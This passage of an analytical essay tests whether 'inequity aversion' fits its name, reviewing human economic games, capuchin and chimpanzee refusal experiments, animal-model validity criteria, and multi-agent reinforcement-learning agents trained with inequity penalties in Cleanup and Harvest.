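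Fehr and Schmidt seem right that they had hedged the original test, and their objection to unspecified norms is good. But their defence also weakens their case, because if many distributions fit the ultimatum game and they picked one, its rough fit to other games is weaker support than it first appears. They also draw some support from their critics' concession that the formula predicts no worse than selfishness in several of the games. That is enough to keep a theory in use, but calling inequity aversion a trait requires evidence that selfishness cannot explain. The ultimatum game and games with punishment provide some evidence of this kind.

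Most of this evidence compared different people in different games. If 40% of one sample share equally in one game and 40% of another sample cooperate in a second game, we can't tell whether the same kind of person did both. In their original paper, Fehr and Schmidt suggested testing this by estimating each person's alpha and beta in one experiment and using them to predict that person's choices in another.

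### The same people in four games

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, ran this test at Royal Holloway. They recruited 72 people, none of them economists, and analysed the 61 whose answers gave a clear alpha and beta. Each person played four two-player games once, taking both roles in games that had two, and did not learn anyone's choices until the end.

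Each person's alpha came from which splits of £20 they would accept as responder. Their beta came from a modified dictator game, in which they chose 21 times between £20 for themselves with nothing for the other player, and an equal amount for both, which ranged from nothing to £20 each. Someone who would give up the £20 for £12 each, but not for £11 each, is indifferent at about £11.50 and has a beta of 1 − 11.5/20, or about 0.43.

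In the third game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player cooperates or defects and the other responds. If both cooperate, they get £14 each. If the first cooperates and the second defects, the second gets £17 and the first £7. The second player should prefer to return cooperation if 14 is greater than 17 − 10β, that is, if β is above 0.3. In the last game, two players can contribute to a common fund. Each pound contributed pays 70p to each player, so it costs the giver 30p and shifts the difference in payoffs by a pound. Here too, people with a β below 0.3 should contribute nothing.

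The table compares each prediction with the choices of the whole group and then with those of the people it was about.

| Choice | Prediction | Whole group | Person by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer | Offer half if beta is above 0.5 | 33 people had such a beta; 29 offered half | 18 of the 33 offered half, as did 11 of the 26 with a lower beta |
| Common fund | Contribute nothing if beta is below 0.3 | 20 people had such a beta; 17 contributed nothing | 7 of the 20 contributed nothing, as did 10 of the other 41 |
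| First move in the dilemma | Cooperate if alpha is below 0.52 | 30 people had such an alpha; 21 cooperated | 10 of the 30 cooperated, as did 11 of the other 31 |
| Reply to cooperation | Defect if beta is below 0.3 | 20 people had such a beta; 38 defected | 16 of the 20 defected, as did 22 of the other 41 |

In the first three rows, the researchers could not reject the formula because the group totals were close enough to its predictions, yet a person's alpha or beta hardly helps to predict what that person did. (The prediction for the first move also assumes that people know how others are likely to respond.) In the last row, far more people defected than the formula allows, but those with a low beta were more likely to defect, and the correlation between beta and returning cooperation was 0.34.

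The two weights were also almost uncorrelated (−0.03), although Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that people with a high alpha tend to have a high beta. And 23 of the 61 people had a beta larger than their alpha, which the formula's restrictions rule out. The restrictions can apparently hold in aggregate even when many individuals violate them. When Blanco and colleagues fitted a single alpha and beta to everyone's choices together, they got 0.91 and 0.38, which satisfy the restrictions and are close to the averages that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed.

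People's choices were not just noise, although each person played each game only once and a single choice is an imprecise measure. People who returned cooperation also made higher ultimatum offers (a correlation of 0.49) and contributed more to the common fund (0.41). They were also more likely to cooperate when they moved first (0.43), which the formula does not predict. Perhaps people who would return cooperation expect others to do so as well.

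Blanco and colleagues think that different motives drive people in different games, and that the formula can mimic each of them. They conclude that it works as an elegant "as if" model in several situations taken separately, but does not consistently describe individuals' preferences. They add that their test was demanding and was not designed to compare rival theories, so another formula might have done no better.

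### Other motives that produce an alpha or a beta

Some people may care about the total amount of money rather than how it is divided. Suppose a person adds a weight $\gamma$ on the sum of both payoffs, and has no dislike of gaps at all:

$$U_i = x_i + \gamma(x_i + x_j).$$

Blanco and colleagues show that in two-player games, a preference for a larger total payoff, with weight $\gamma$ on the total, can be rewritten in Fehr and Schmidt's form. Dividing the utility by $1+2\gamma$, which changes no choices, gives a beta of $\gamma/(1+2\gamma)$ and an alpha of minus the same amount. If $\gamma$ is 1, beta is one third. In the modified dictator game, a person with this preference gives up the £20 for £14 each because the total rises from £20 to £28. In the dilemma, the same person returns cooperation because that produces a total of £28, while defecting produces £24. The researcher would record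 a beta above 0.3 and correctly predict that the person will return cooperation, even though the person has no aversion to inequity.

Concern for whoever is worst off is also hard to distinguish from inequity aversion, because people who are ahead and want to help the poorer player make the same choices as people who dislike their own lead. Economists call this concern a maximin preference, meaning a preference for making the smallest payoff as large as possible. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality aversion, efficiency and maximin preferences in simple distribution experiments*, compared these motives. They found that a mixture of concern for the total, concern for the worst off and self-interest could account for most choices, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's formula missed important patterns. A later exchange concerned whether economics students choose differently from other people in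 such experiments.

Neither motive explains why responders turn down small shares, because refusing lowers the total and leaves the worst-off player with less. These motives therefore cast much more doubt on the interpretation of beta than on that of alpha.

The main rival explanation for the behavior attributed to alpha is that people react to the proposer's intentions. In an experiment by Blount (1995), which Fehr and Schmidt discuss, some responders knew that the proposer had chosen the offer, while others knew that a random device had produced it. Some people refused unequal offers even from the random device, so at least part of the dislike seems to concern the outcome itself. But responders demanded significantly more when a person had made the offer.

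If someone's minimum acceptable share rose from 0.2 with the random device to 0.3 with a human proposer, their alpha would rise from 1/3 to 3/4, even though the payoffs on offer were the same. Fehr and Schmidt accept that alpha differs between the two conditions. They suggest treating it as shorthand that can include a reaction to intentions, and they expect it to stay constant across games in which people choose deliberately. The results of Blanco and colleagues count against that expectation. However, Fehr and Schmidt also cite two studies that found no sign of a reaction to intentions.

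### Children, and adults with a teacher

If alpha and beta measure different things, they might also develop at different ages. Children start to refuse having less than a partner at about four, and having more at about eight. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake et al., 2015) found the first kind of refusal in all seven societies and the second in only three. This supports treating the two aversions separately, and suggests that the aversion to having more is more dependent on what children learn from the people around them.

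Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, tried to teach adults an aversion to getting more than others. They recruited 200 Americans online for each of two experiments. Participants first played the ultimatum game as responders, with offers from 10% to 90% of the money. They then accepted or refused offers on behalf of another responder, the "Teacher", who told them after each decision what the right answer would have been. Finally, they played for themselves again. One group's Teacher refused only low offers, while the other's also refused offers that gave the Teacher more than half.

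The second group became more willing than the first to refuse offers that were generous to them. On a scale from 0 to 1, refusal rates differed by 0.10 for offers of 70% and 0.15 for offers of 90%. In the second experiment, the groups still differed by 0.12 on offers of 90%, even though the Teacher gave no feedback on the most extreme offers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people had worked out the Teacher's underlying preference and partly adopted it.

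An eLife reviewer pointed out that there was no group without a Teacher. In the second experiment, the groups differed on the most generous offers because the first group came to refuse them less often, while the second group did not change significantly. Participants may therefore have learned from the first Teacher to accept generous offers, rather than from the second to refuse them. The editors rated the evidence "incomplete". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stricter control groups would help, although in an earlier study of low offers they found little spontaneous change in people whose Teacher answered at random.

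Calling the taught behaviour inequity aversion in Fehr and Schmidt's sense raises a further difficulty. Refusing 90% of the money requires a beta above 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, under their formula, and refusing 70% requires one above 1.75. Both values exceed their limit for beta. Either some people have preferences Fehr and Schmidt considered implausible, or people refuse generous offers for a reason outside the formula, such as wanting to follow what looks like a rule.

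### The links, graded

An agent called inequity averse should not have to satisfy predictions that people themselves fail. For example, an agent whose beta-like behaviour exceeds its alpha-like behaviour would resemble more than a third of the participants at Royal Holloway. The grades below apply to the human evidence, and the grade for a link that rests on one study could still change.

| Link | Grade | Main reason |
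|---|---|---|
| People give up money to refuse a small share | Well supported | Many ultimatum experiments, some with very high stakes |
| Aversion to having less appears earlier and more widely than aversion to having more | Well supported | Studies of children in several societies |
| Competition hides inequity aversion when no single player can prevent a gap | Well supported | Market experiments in four countries, though selfishness predicts the same |
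| Refusals depend on the payoffs alone | Disputed | Blount's responders demanded more from people than from a random device; other studies found no effect of intentions |
| Sharing by people who are ahead comes from dislike of the gap | Disputed | Concern for the total or for the worst off can produce the same choices |
| A person's beta predicts whether that person returns cooperation | Disputed | Blanco and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34, but the group defected far more than predicted |
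| People can learn aversion to having more, and extend it to new offers | Disputed | Zhang and colleagues had no group without a Teacher |
| Equal pay is equitable whatever people put in | Failed | Adams and the ledger clerks |
| Dictators give half or nothing | Failed | Most gave something in between in one of the main experiments |
| Alpha is at least as large as beta in each person, and the two rise together | Failed | 23 of 61 people broke the first rule, and the correlation was −0.03 |
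| A person's alpha and beta predict that person's offers, contributions and first moves | Failed | Little or no relation in Blanco and colleagues' data |

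## How was the same name tested in animals?

Researchers who study animals can't explain a game to their subjects beforehand or ask about their reasons afterwards, as economists can with people, so they are in much the same position as someone testing a trained policy. Since 2003, they have argued over whether "inequity aversion" is the right name for what a monkey does when its neighbour gets better food.

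### Cucumber and grapes

Brosnan and de Waal (2003), in *Monkeys reject unequal pay*, tested brown capuchin monkeys in pairs, sitting side by side with a mesh between them. The experimenter gave a monkey a small granite rock as a token and held out an open palm. If the monkey put the rock in the palm within 60 seconds, it got either a quarter of a slice of cucumber or a grape from a bowl that both monkeys could see. The monkeys readily worked for cucumber when nothing better was available, but when they could choose, they took the grape at least 90% of the time.

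The partner went first, and the two then took turns until each had had 25 trials. The test had four versions, and the subject got cucumber in all of them. In the equality test, both monkeys exchanged tokens for cucumber. In the inequality test, the partner got a grape for its token. In the effort control, the partner got a grape without returning a token. In the food control, there was no partner, and the experimenter put a grape where the partner would have sat, so grapes piled up over the session.

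A monkey refused if it did not return the token or did not take the food. Some monkeys threw the rock or the cucumber out of the chamber. Only females had reacted to the inequality in preliminary tests, and the main results come from five females who took each test twice. Duncan (2003), in *Yerkes study*, gives the rates of completed exchange, from which the refusal rates can be calculated.

| Test | What happened to the grape | Completed | Refused |
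|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | There was none | 95% | 5% |
| Inequality | The partner earned it with a token | 60% | 40% |
| Effort control | The partner got it for nothing | 20% | 80% |
| Food control | It went to an empty place | 55% | 45% |

### A refusal that widens the gap

Brosnan and de Waal took the term "inequity aversion" from Fehr and Schmidt, but the formula does not predict these refusals. Suppose the cucumber is worth $c$ to the subject and the grape is worth $g$. Accepting the cucumber gives $c - \alpha(g - c)$. Refusing it gives $-\alpha g$, because the partner keeps the grape either way. Accepting is therefore better by

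$$(1+\alpha)\,c,$$

which is positive for every alpha the formula allows and grows as alpha rises. A monkey that followed the formula would always take the cucumber, and the more it disliked having less, the more reason it would have to do so. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, a refusal also takes away the proposer's money.

Henrich raised this problem in *Inequity Aversion in Capuchins?* (2004). In *Brosnan and de Waal reply* (2004), the two researchers accepted that the monkeys could not change the division. They said they had been looking for an evolutionary precursor of inequity aversion, a negative reaction to getting less, rather than the full human response. In *Evolution of responses to (un)fairness* (2014), Brosnan and de Waal added that people also refuse when refusing hurts only themselves, at about half the rate seen in the ultimatum game. They suggested that protesting can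 benefit an animal in the long run, because it may get a larger share or find a better partner.

This is a reasonable defence of the claim that monkeys react to inequity. But that claim differs from Fehr and Schmidt's, and it still requires that the monkeys react to what the partner gets.

### Better food that nobody gets

A rival explanation is that the monkeys were disappointed by the cucumber because they had seen a grape and expected or wanted it. The food control tests this by presenting a grape that no other monkey receives. If the partner matters, refusals should be much rarer in this control, but they were slightly more common than in the inequality test (45% against 40%).

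Brosnan and de Waal relied instead on how refusals changed during a session. Refusals rose when a partner was getting grapes and fell when the grapes went to an empty place. With five monkeys, their original statistical test could not have produced a p-value below 0.06. In their 2004 reply, they compared how steeply refusals changed across trials and reported a clear difference (p < 0.001). The degrees of freedom they give suggest the new analysis counted trials rather than monkeys as separate observations. If so, the result is better evidence about these five animals than about capuchins in general.

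Still, the fall in refusals gives their interpretation some support, because the pile of grapes kept growing and simple frustration should have grown with it. But a monkey may get used to a pile that nobody touches, while a partner eating a grape every round keeps drawing its attention to the grapes.

Later experiments used two monkeys in the control because a monkey may be uneasy on its own. The experimenter showed both monkeys a grape and then gave both cucumber. Brosnan (2023), in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, writes that neither kind of control had a strong effect, which is hard to reconcile with a 45% refusal rate in the first experiment. National Geographic's *Envious capuchin monkeys react badly to raw deals* describes a follow-up with 13 capuchins that also tried to rule out frustration at having had grapes in earlier trials. The follow-up again found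 a reaction to unequal treatment.

### A machine in place of the experimenter

Even when the next cage is empty, a person is still handing out the food. Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017), in *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, proposed that chimpanzees refuse poor food because the experimenter could have given them something better and didn't. (This is the psychologist Jan Engelmann, not the economist who worked on the human experiments.)

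Nine chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo were the subjects. Each subject first pulled a tool out of an apparatus. Either a person or a machine then put one piece of food on a table and another in a trap, and the subject could reach the table by pushing the tool back in. The good food always landed on the table on the partner's side and in the trap on the subject's side. In half the sessions there was no partner, but the good food still went to the empty side.

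Inequity aversion predicts more refusals when a partner is present, whether a person or a machine hands out the food. Frustrated expectation predicts the same refusal rate in all four conditions, because the good food is always in view. Social disappointment predicts more refusals when a person hands out the food than when a machine does, with or without a partner.

The chimpanzees refused in 26.1% of trials with the person and 2.4% with the machine. Having a partner made no detectable difference with the machine, but the chimpanzees refused the person more often when there was no partner, perhaps because watching another chimpanzee eat triggers competition for food and makes it harder to refuse.

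Each chimpanzee met either the person or the machine, so part of the difference between the two could come from which animals were in which group. But the evidence against inequity aversion comes from comparing tests with and without a partner, and every chimpanzee was tested both ways. Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on macaques in *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*. According to Technology Networks' *How Did Humans Evolve Their Sense of Fairness?*, the macaques almost never refused food from the machine but refused it in more than 20% of trials with a person. The researchers attributed this to social disappointment and some competition for food.

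### The pooled evidence

Most of these experiments are very small, so Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, collected the original data from 23 of the 30 eligible studies. The data contain 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. In every study, an animal could accept or reject a reward. Ritov and colleagues labelled each condition by whether a partner was getting a better deal and by whether somebody handled or ate better food in front of the subject.

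In the preregistered main analysis, a partner's better deal multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.3 (log-odds increase 0.257, 95% interval −0.029 to 0.543, p = 0.09), though the interval includes zero. Presenting better food multiplied the odds by about 1.7 (log-odds increase 0.513, 95% interval 0.108 to 0.955, p = 0.03).

They then kept only conditions in which better food was visible and tested whether a partner receiving it changed how often animals refused. The estimate was close to zero, at −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347), but the data don't rule out a modest effect. If animals refuse 20% of the time when nobody gets the better food, the interval allows for a refusal rate of about 14% to 26% when a partner does. For capuchins alone, the estimate was 0.332 (−0.156 to 0.830), based on only 30 monkeys in three studies. The name is therefore poorly supported as a description of animals in general,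 but whether it fits capuchins is still open.

Ritov and colleagues also point out that similar procedures do show an effect of comparison in people, beyond that of disappointment, so the method can detect comparison when it is there.

### The case for the defence

In a 2023 article, Brosnan anticipated much of the meta-analysis. Animals seem to react only when they have to work for the food. Refusing also means giving up food, so the tests measure whether an animal is upset enough to do that, and they may miss animals that notice the inequity and eat anyway. Some "low-value" foods may be too good to refuse, and hungry animals refuse less.

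The meta-analysis covered only conditions in which the subject had a task, so the absence of a task does not explain its result. Ritov and colleagues reply that hunger and the value of the food should suppress disappointment as well as inequity aversion, yet they did find disappointment. This seems a good answer to that objection. They concede that some species may react to inequity in other settings. Their analysis also left out the dog studies, which have often reported inequity aversion but measured it differently.

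Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) reported new evidence for the name in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*. In a token exchange with a person, a bonobo's odds of completing the exchange were about three times higher when its partner got the same food than when the partner got better food. The researchers then repeated Engelmann's machine experiment with six bonobos. The bonobos refused most often when the machine handed out the food and a partner was there to get the better piece, as predicted by inequity aversion but not by social disappointment.

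But the partner had no such effect when a person handed out the food. The researchers have no good explanation for this difference, which is especially puzzling because their first experiment also used a person. They tested only three bonobos with the machine, and they describe their support for inequity aversion as cautious, which is fair.

Researchers can always find some difference in seating, hunger or friendship that might explain why one experiment worked and another failed. Some of these explanations may be correct, but each needs a test on new animals. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* notes that experiments have consistently found that capuchins reciprocate food sharing, whereas results on inequity vary with apparently minor details.

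### Naming a rat "depressed"

Psychiatric research has a similar problem with animal models. A researcher does something to a rat, sees it change, and calls the result a model of depression. *The validity of animal models of depression* (Willner, 1984) assessed eighteen such models by three criteria. Belzung and Lemoine (2011) trace the history in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*. Willner told them that the idea of construct validity came from Cronbach and Meehl.

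*Predictive validity* concerns whether the model can be used to identify treatments that work in people. The model should respond to all effective antidepressants, whatever their kind, and not to drugs that don't work. Drugs that are more potent in patients should also be more potent in the model.

For *face validity*, the model should resemble depression in several respects that are specific to depression and occur together in some group of patients, and it should have no features that patients lack. Antidepressants should also work in the model mainly after repeated doses, as they do in patients.

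*Construct validity* concerns the theory behind the model. Researchers should be able to interpret both the animal's behaviour and the human symptom unambiguously, the two should be homologous, and the symptom should have an established empirical and theoretical connection with depression.

Five of the eighteen models could be judged only on prediction, seven on prediction and resemblance, and six potentially on all three criteria. One of the five used rats that kill mice. Many antidepressants stop the killing, but so do stimulants and some antihistamines, and nobody claimed that the rats' behavior resembled depression.

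Another model relied on the fact that antidepressants strengthen the effects of amphetamine. They appear to do so by slowing the liver's breakdown of amphetamine, so more of it reaches the brain. The test gave the expected result with many antidepressants, but for a reason unrelated to mood.

Reserpine gave a superficially better model. The drug leaves animals cold and motionless with drooping eyelids, and antidepressants reverse the cold and the drooping. But Willner found that antidepressants often fail to restore movement, and that animals that do get up sniff and walk forwards for hours without stopping.

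The capuchin refusals have considerable face validity, since an annoyed monkey throwing away its cucumber looks like an underpaid worker. Most of the problems with this interpretation appeared when later controls tested it. An inequity-trained agent could also have face validity but fail the controls. The motionless agents in Demir and colleagues' game would have counted as refusing under a scoring rule like the one for capuchins, regardless of why they stopped.

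### What carries over to artificial agents

The no-partner control and the control with better food that nobody receives can also be used with trained agents. A researcher can remove the other agents from a game and leave the apples. An agent that always had company in training may behave oddly alone, so it is worth running a second version, as with the capuchins, in which the partner stays but gets no more than the subject. The preference test is also needed, because a refusal means little unless the agent normally takes the smaller reward and prefers the larger one.

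Reloading the saved policy easily removes frustration left over from earlier sessions. Frustration can remain within a session, because an agent that has a memory, or that receives its own smoothed reward as an input, may react to its own past rewards rather than to another agent's.

Most apple games have no direct counterpart to the machine control, because the apples grow by themselves and there is nobody for an agent to be disappointed in. The control would matter for an agent trained in a game where another agent hands out the rewards. Hunger, rank and friendship can't explain an agent's behavior unless a designer builds something like them into the game.

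Small samples are less of a problem with trained agents than with animals, but only if researchers count agents rather than test games. A thousand test games with one agent, like a thousand trials with one monkey, reliably show what that individual does. To learn what the reward term does, researchers need to train many agents separately from different random starting points.

Willner's requirement of homology is the hardest to apply to artificial agents. Humans and capuchins share ancestors, which gives some reason to suspect that similar behaviour has a similar source, though Brosnan warns that even related species can reach the same behaviour by different mechanisms. An artificial agent doesn't share this ancestry, so its resemblance to human behaviour is weaker evidence of a similar source.

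Nobody had rewarded the capuchins for refusing cucumber, so their refusals at least needed an explanation. An agent trained with an inequity penalty may have learned to refuse in a particular game because refusing increased its reward, so researchers would learn much less from seeing it refuse there. A comparable test would have to put the agent in a situation its training did not cover.

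## What have experiments with inequity-averse agents shown?

Nearly every experiment with an inequity penalty has tested agents in the same game they trained in. Later work builds on the experiments that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) reported in *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, an early version of their paper. The published title replaces "resolves" with "improves cooperation in", which fits the results better.

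### Cleaning, harvesting and fining

An intertemporal social dilemma is a game in which selfish behaviour benefits the individual immediately but harms the group later. Hughes and colleagues built two such games for groups of five agents. Each agent learned separately and saw only the small part of the map around it.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field as long as a river some distance away is clean enough. Waste keeps appearing until it covers 40% of the river, and each episode starts with the river too dirty for any apples to grow. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent that is cleaning can't eat. Each agent therefore does best by staying in the field while others clean.

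In Harvest, whether an apple grows back depends on how many apples are left within two cells. The chance that it regrows on each step is 0.05 with three or more apples nearby, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none. If an agent eats the last apples in a patch, the patch stops regrowing for all agents.

In both games, an agent can fire a fining beam at another agent. A hit lowers the firing agent's reward by 1 and the other agent's reward by 50. There is no penalty for a miss.

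The researchers first checked that these games were dilemmas. They took away some agents' ability to clean, or blocked some from eating in sparse patches, and compared what each kind of agent earned. Free riders earned more than cooperators in the same group, but a group of cooperators earned more than a group of free riders.

Hughes and colleagues then tested aversion to being ahead and aversion to being behind separately. In Cleanup, when all five agents were averse to being ahead, two agents in each group cleaned consistently and the group's total reward was large. Aversion to being behind did not help. They explain that an agent that is ahead can shrink its penalty fastest by cleaning, because this grows apples for the others.

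In Harvest, aversion to being ahead helped only a little, even when all five agents had it. Aversion to being behind helped much more, and one averse agent in five was enough, because it fined agents that ate too much. The fines used up a great deal of the reward, and the researchers call this form of cooperation "grossly inefficient".

Like the studies of children, these results support treating the two aversions as separate. Agents that dislike being ahead are easy to exploit, so the aversion works only if most of the group shares it.

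Peer reviewers of the paper by Hughes and colleagues raised two further doubts. One thought the results seemed "cherry-picked" from selected games and settings, but raised the paper's score after reading the reply. Another asked what the method was for, since a designer who controls every agent could simply reward them all for the group's total.

The supplement answers that the researchers want to understand which individual tendencies help people cooperate, and to build agents with those tendencies. This is a good answer, but it makes the name matter more than it would in engineering, where a reward term can have any name as long as it works. In a study of how people cooperate, the term must also resemble something in people.

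### The penalty has to arrive on time

Hughes and colleagues also delayed the penalties. In Cleanup, a delayed penalty for being ahead no longer helped. In Harvest, effective policing developed only if the penalty for being behind arrived while others were overeating.

Researchers conclude that the inequity-aversion term works as an early warning. The damage from eating the last apple in a patch appears long afterwards, so it is hard for a learning algorithm to link the two, whereas an inequity penalty arrives within a few steps.

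This test rules out the explanation that any extra penalty of about the right size would have worked. It doesn't show that the comparison between agents matters, because a well-timed penalty based on something else might work too. It also makes the term look less like a preference, because Fehr and Schmidt's players care about how the money is finally divided, and their formula doesn't account for a delay of some seconds.

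### Weights that no longer mean the same thing

An apple stays in the smoothed reward, so it counts $1/(1-d)$ times in total at a combined decay of $d$. The table shows how this affects the weights that worked best, for an agent that stays ahead of all the others (beta) or behind them (alpha). The calculation is illustrative because Hughes and colleagues do not state their decay, and it ignores discounting and the end of the episode.

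| Combined decay | Times an apple counts | Beta of 0.05 acts like | Alpha of 5 acts like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 | 500 |

The same beta can therefore represent a fairly ordinary human dislike of being ahead or one that no economist has proposed, depending on the combined decay, which has nothing to do with fairness. Demir and colleagues used a combined decay of 0.891 in their later experiments. At that value, each apple counts about nine times, so a beta of 0.05 acts like a beta of 0.46.

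The early version of the paper also gives a different formula, which multiplies each agent's smoothed reward by its reward at that step. Under that formula, a penalty can occur only on steps when at least one agent receives a reward, and the table does not apply.

The supplement has a theoretical argument for why aversion to being ahead leads to cooperation, and it needs a large beta as well. Suppose that in the short term a cooperator earns $c$, a free rider earns the larger amount $d$ (no longer the decay), and a share $q$ of a large group cooperates. A free rider is ahead only of the cooperators, so its average lead is $q(d-c)$ and its utility is

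$$d - \beta q(d-c).$$

This is less than $c$ only if $\beta q$ is greater than 1. Since $q$ can't exceed 1, $\beta$ must be greater than 1 even if almost everyone else cooperates. Hughes and colleagues say only that $\beta$ is positive. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out values above 1 for people, so the argument could hold for agents whose penalties build up over many steps, but it can't by itself explain cooperation among people who fit the original formula.

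The fining beam shows how much alpha has changed. Take two agents with 10 and 14 apples and apply the original formula with an alpha of 5 and a beta of 0.05. The poorer agent's utility is 10 − 5 × 4 = −10. If it fines the other, the payoffs become 9 and −36, and its utility rises to 9 − 0.05 × 45 = 6.75, even though the gap has grown from 4 to 45.

With the weights that Blanco and colleagues fitted to their whole group of human players, 0.91 and 0.38, the same fine would lower utility from 6.36 to −8.1. A person with these weights would not impose the fine unless it was likely to change how the other player behaved later.

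Smoothing the rewards doesn't remove the problem. At a decay of 0.95, an agent that ate an apple at every step would have a smoothed reward of at most 20, so a fine of 50 leaves a larger gap than the one it closes, at least between agents with no earlier fines. The policing in Harvest fits a dislike of being behind but is hard to describe as a dislike of inequality.

### Three games with a button

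The supplement also has a small construct validation, although Hughes and colleagues do not call it that. They built three games modelled on the dictator game. Two agents sit in separate rooms and eat apples, and one of them has a button.

| Game | Apples at the start | What the button does | Who pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate | All in the left room | Moves the left agent's uneaten apples to the right room | Left agents averse to being ahead |
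| Give | Twice as many on the left | Adds apples on the right, at no cost to the left agent | Left agents averse to being ahead |
| Take | Twice as many on the left | Removes the left agent's uneaten apples | Right agents averse to being behind |

A selfish agent has no reason to press any of these buttons, and the agents without a penalty behaved as predicted. Agents averse to being ahead pressed significantly more often in Give and Dictate, even though pressing in Dictate could only reduce their own apples. Agents averse to being behind pressed in Take, where pressing gained them no apples.

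This is better evidence for the name "inequity aversion" than agents collecting more apples in Cleanup, because the predictions come from a theory of people's choices, the games look quite unlike Cleanup and Harvest, and the two aversions led to different actions.

The Dictate result depends on the weights. As in the dictator game, giving increases an agent's utility under the original formula only if beta is above 0.5, so an agent with a beta of 0.05 on the scale used for humans would eat everything and never press. Hughes and colleagues do not state which alpha, beta or decay they used in the button games. If they kept beta at 0.05, the agents shared because smoothing had inflated its effect.

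They also write that Fehr and Schmidt's model fits dictator games in which most people give between 10% and 50%, although the intermediate gifts are evidence against it.

The experiments lack several controls, including a game in which both rooms start with the same number of apples. In every game, the agent with the button started on the side of the gap that made pressing attractive, so an agent that had learned to press whenever it saw a button would look the same as one that responded to the gap. Counting presses also doesn't show how the apples were divided at the end. For example, an agent that presses immediately in Dictate gives away everything and reverses the inequality.

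Other motives would produce the same presses. An agent that liked others to do well would press in Give, and also in Dictate if that preference were strong enough. An agent that wanted to win would press in Take.

Finally, the paper does not describe moving agents from Cleanup or Harvest into the button games. The agents presumably learned in the button games with the penalty switched on, so pressing would have raised the reward they were trained to maximise. If so, the games show that the formula rewards these presses and that the algorithm can find them, but they do not test whether behaviour learned in one game transfers to another.

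### Other laboratories, other results

Mohamed and colleagues retrained Hughes and colleagues' agent with a different learning algorithm. They tuned the weights on a few runs, then trained eight new groups with the chosen settings. Their results in Cleanup with five agents largely match the original ones.

| Reward term in Cleanup | Apples for the group | Apples for the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
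| None | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion | 964 | 96 |
| Empathetic influence | 1,530 | 0 |

Agents with the inequity term collected fewer apples than agents with the benevolent term but shared them much more equally, as the term's name suggests. With the benevolent term, the poorest agents did nearly all the cleaning and the richest did almost none. Measuring only the group's total would have missed this difference.

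In the tuning runs, the agents stopped eating altogether when the penalty for being ahead was strong. This is consistent with the formula, because not eating avoids a lead, but people who dislike being better off than their neighbours do not usually respond by giving up food.

The researchers think the problem arises because an agent that has just eaten appears to be ahead of one that is cleaning, although the cleaner will soon have apples too. They then built a version in which each agent estimates the others' rewards from its own experience and adds a forecast of what they will earn. This version produced 1,353 apples, of which the poorest agent got 252. Each agent took about a fifth of the apples and did a similar share of the cleaning.

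The penalty formula was the same, and only the measure of how well each agent was doing had changed. Mohamed and colleagues did not isolate the reason for the improvement, but the result suggests that a definition of "inequity aversion" has to specify more than alpha and beta.

Tuning gave the original agent a weak penalty, with a beta of 0.03 and an alpha of 0 in both the three-agent and seven-agent settings. An alpha of 0 means these agents have no aversion to having less than others. That aversion is the half of the trait with the best evidence in people, yet the agents are still called inequity-averse.

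The behaviour that least fits the name "inequity-averse" appeared in a game called Escape Room. Three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, to open a door that gives 10 to every agent standing at it. The inequity-trained agents, with an alpha of 0 and a beta of 1, earned the highest possible total of 17 in every run, but the same two agents collected 10 in every episode and the same three lost 1. The smoothed rewards reset with each episode, so unfairness in earlier episodes adds nothing to the penalty.

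In a seven-agent version of Harvest, groups with the inequity term ended with an average total of −1,935, against 211 for selfish agents. Only fines can push a total that low. The experiment does not refute the earlier result, because the average varied enormously between runs and the group size, learning algorithm and field of view differed from the original, but it does show that the benefit of alpha in Harvest is fragile.

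A control term that only rescaled each agent's own reward, and did not depend on the other agents, gave a total of 302 and left the poorest agent better off than any other term did.

In Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues also made apples worth 2 instead of 1 to two of the five agents. An agent that minded being ahead should then eat less or clean more. Those two ate about as many apples as the others and ended with roughly twice the reward, even when the inequity term used everyone's true rewards. The penalty was weak, and a stronger one might have had an effect, but the agents did not correct the inequality at the settings that worked best.

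*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* compared pairs of agents that had Hughes and colleagues' term with selfish pairs, in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Pairs with the term scored 0.60 for equality of reward, where 1 means equal shares, and selfish pairs scored 0.34. But pairs with the term cleaned no more than selfish pairs (0.17 against 0.18) and earned only slightly more (0.14 per step against 0.12). Their shares were more equal mainly because the agent that did not clean left some apples for the other.

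The paper's own reward term has separate settings for altruism and fairness. When the researchers strengthened altruism, agents cleaned more. When they strengthened fairness, agents divided both the apples and the cleaning more evenly, but total cleaning hardly changed.

This is the kind of dissociation that Cronbach and Meehl asked for. The fairness setting comes from a different formula than Fehr and Schmidt's, but the inequity-averse pairs show a similar pattern, with more equality and no more work. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the original finding that aversion to being ahead makes agents clean. The difference may be due to the number of players or to the weights, which the paper does not report for its inequity-averse agents.

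In Harvest, inequity-averse agents in the same comparison earned less than selfish ones and shared slightly less equally (0.93 against 0.99). The researchers trained each method with only one random seed there, which makes small differences weak evidence.

### When the players are not equals

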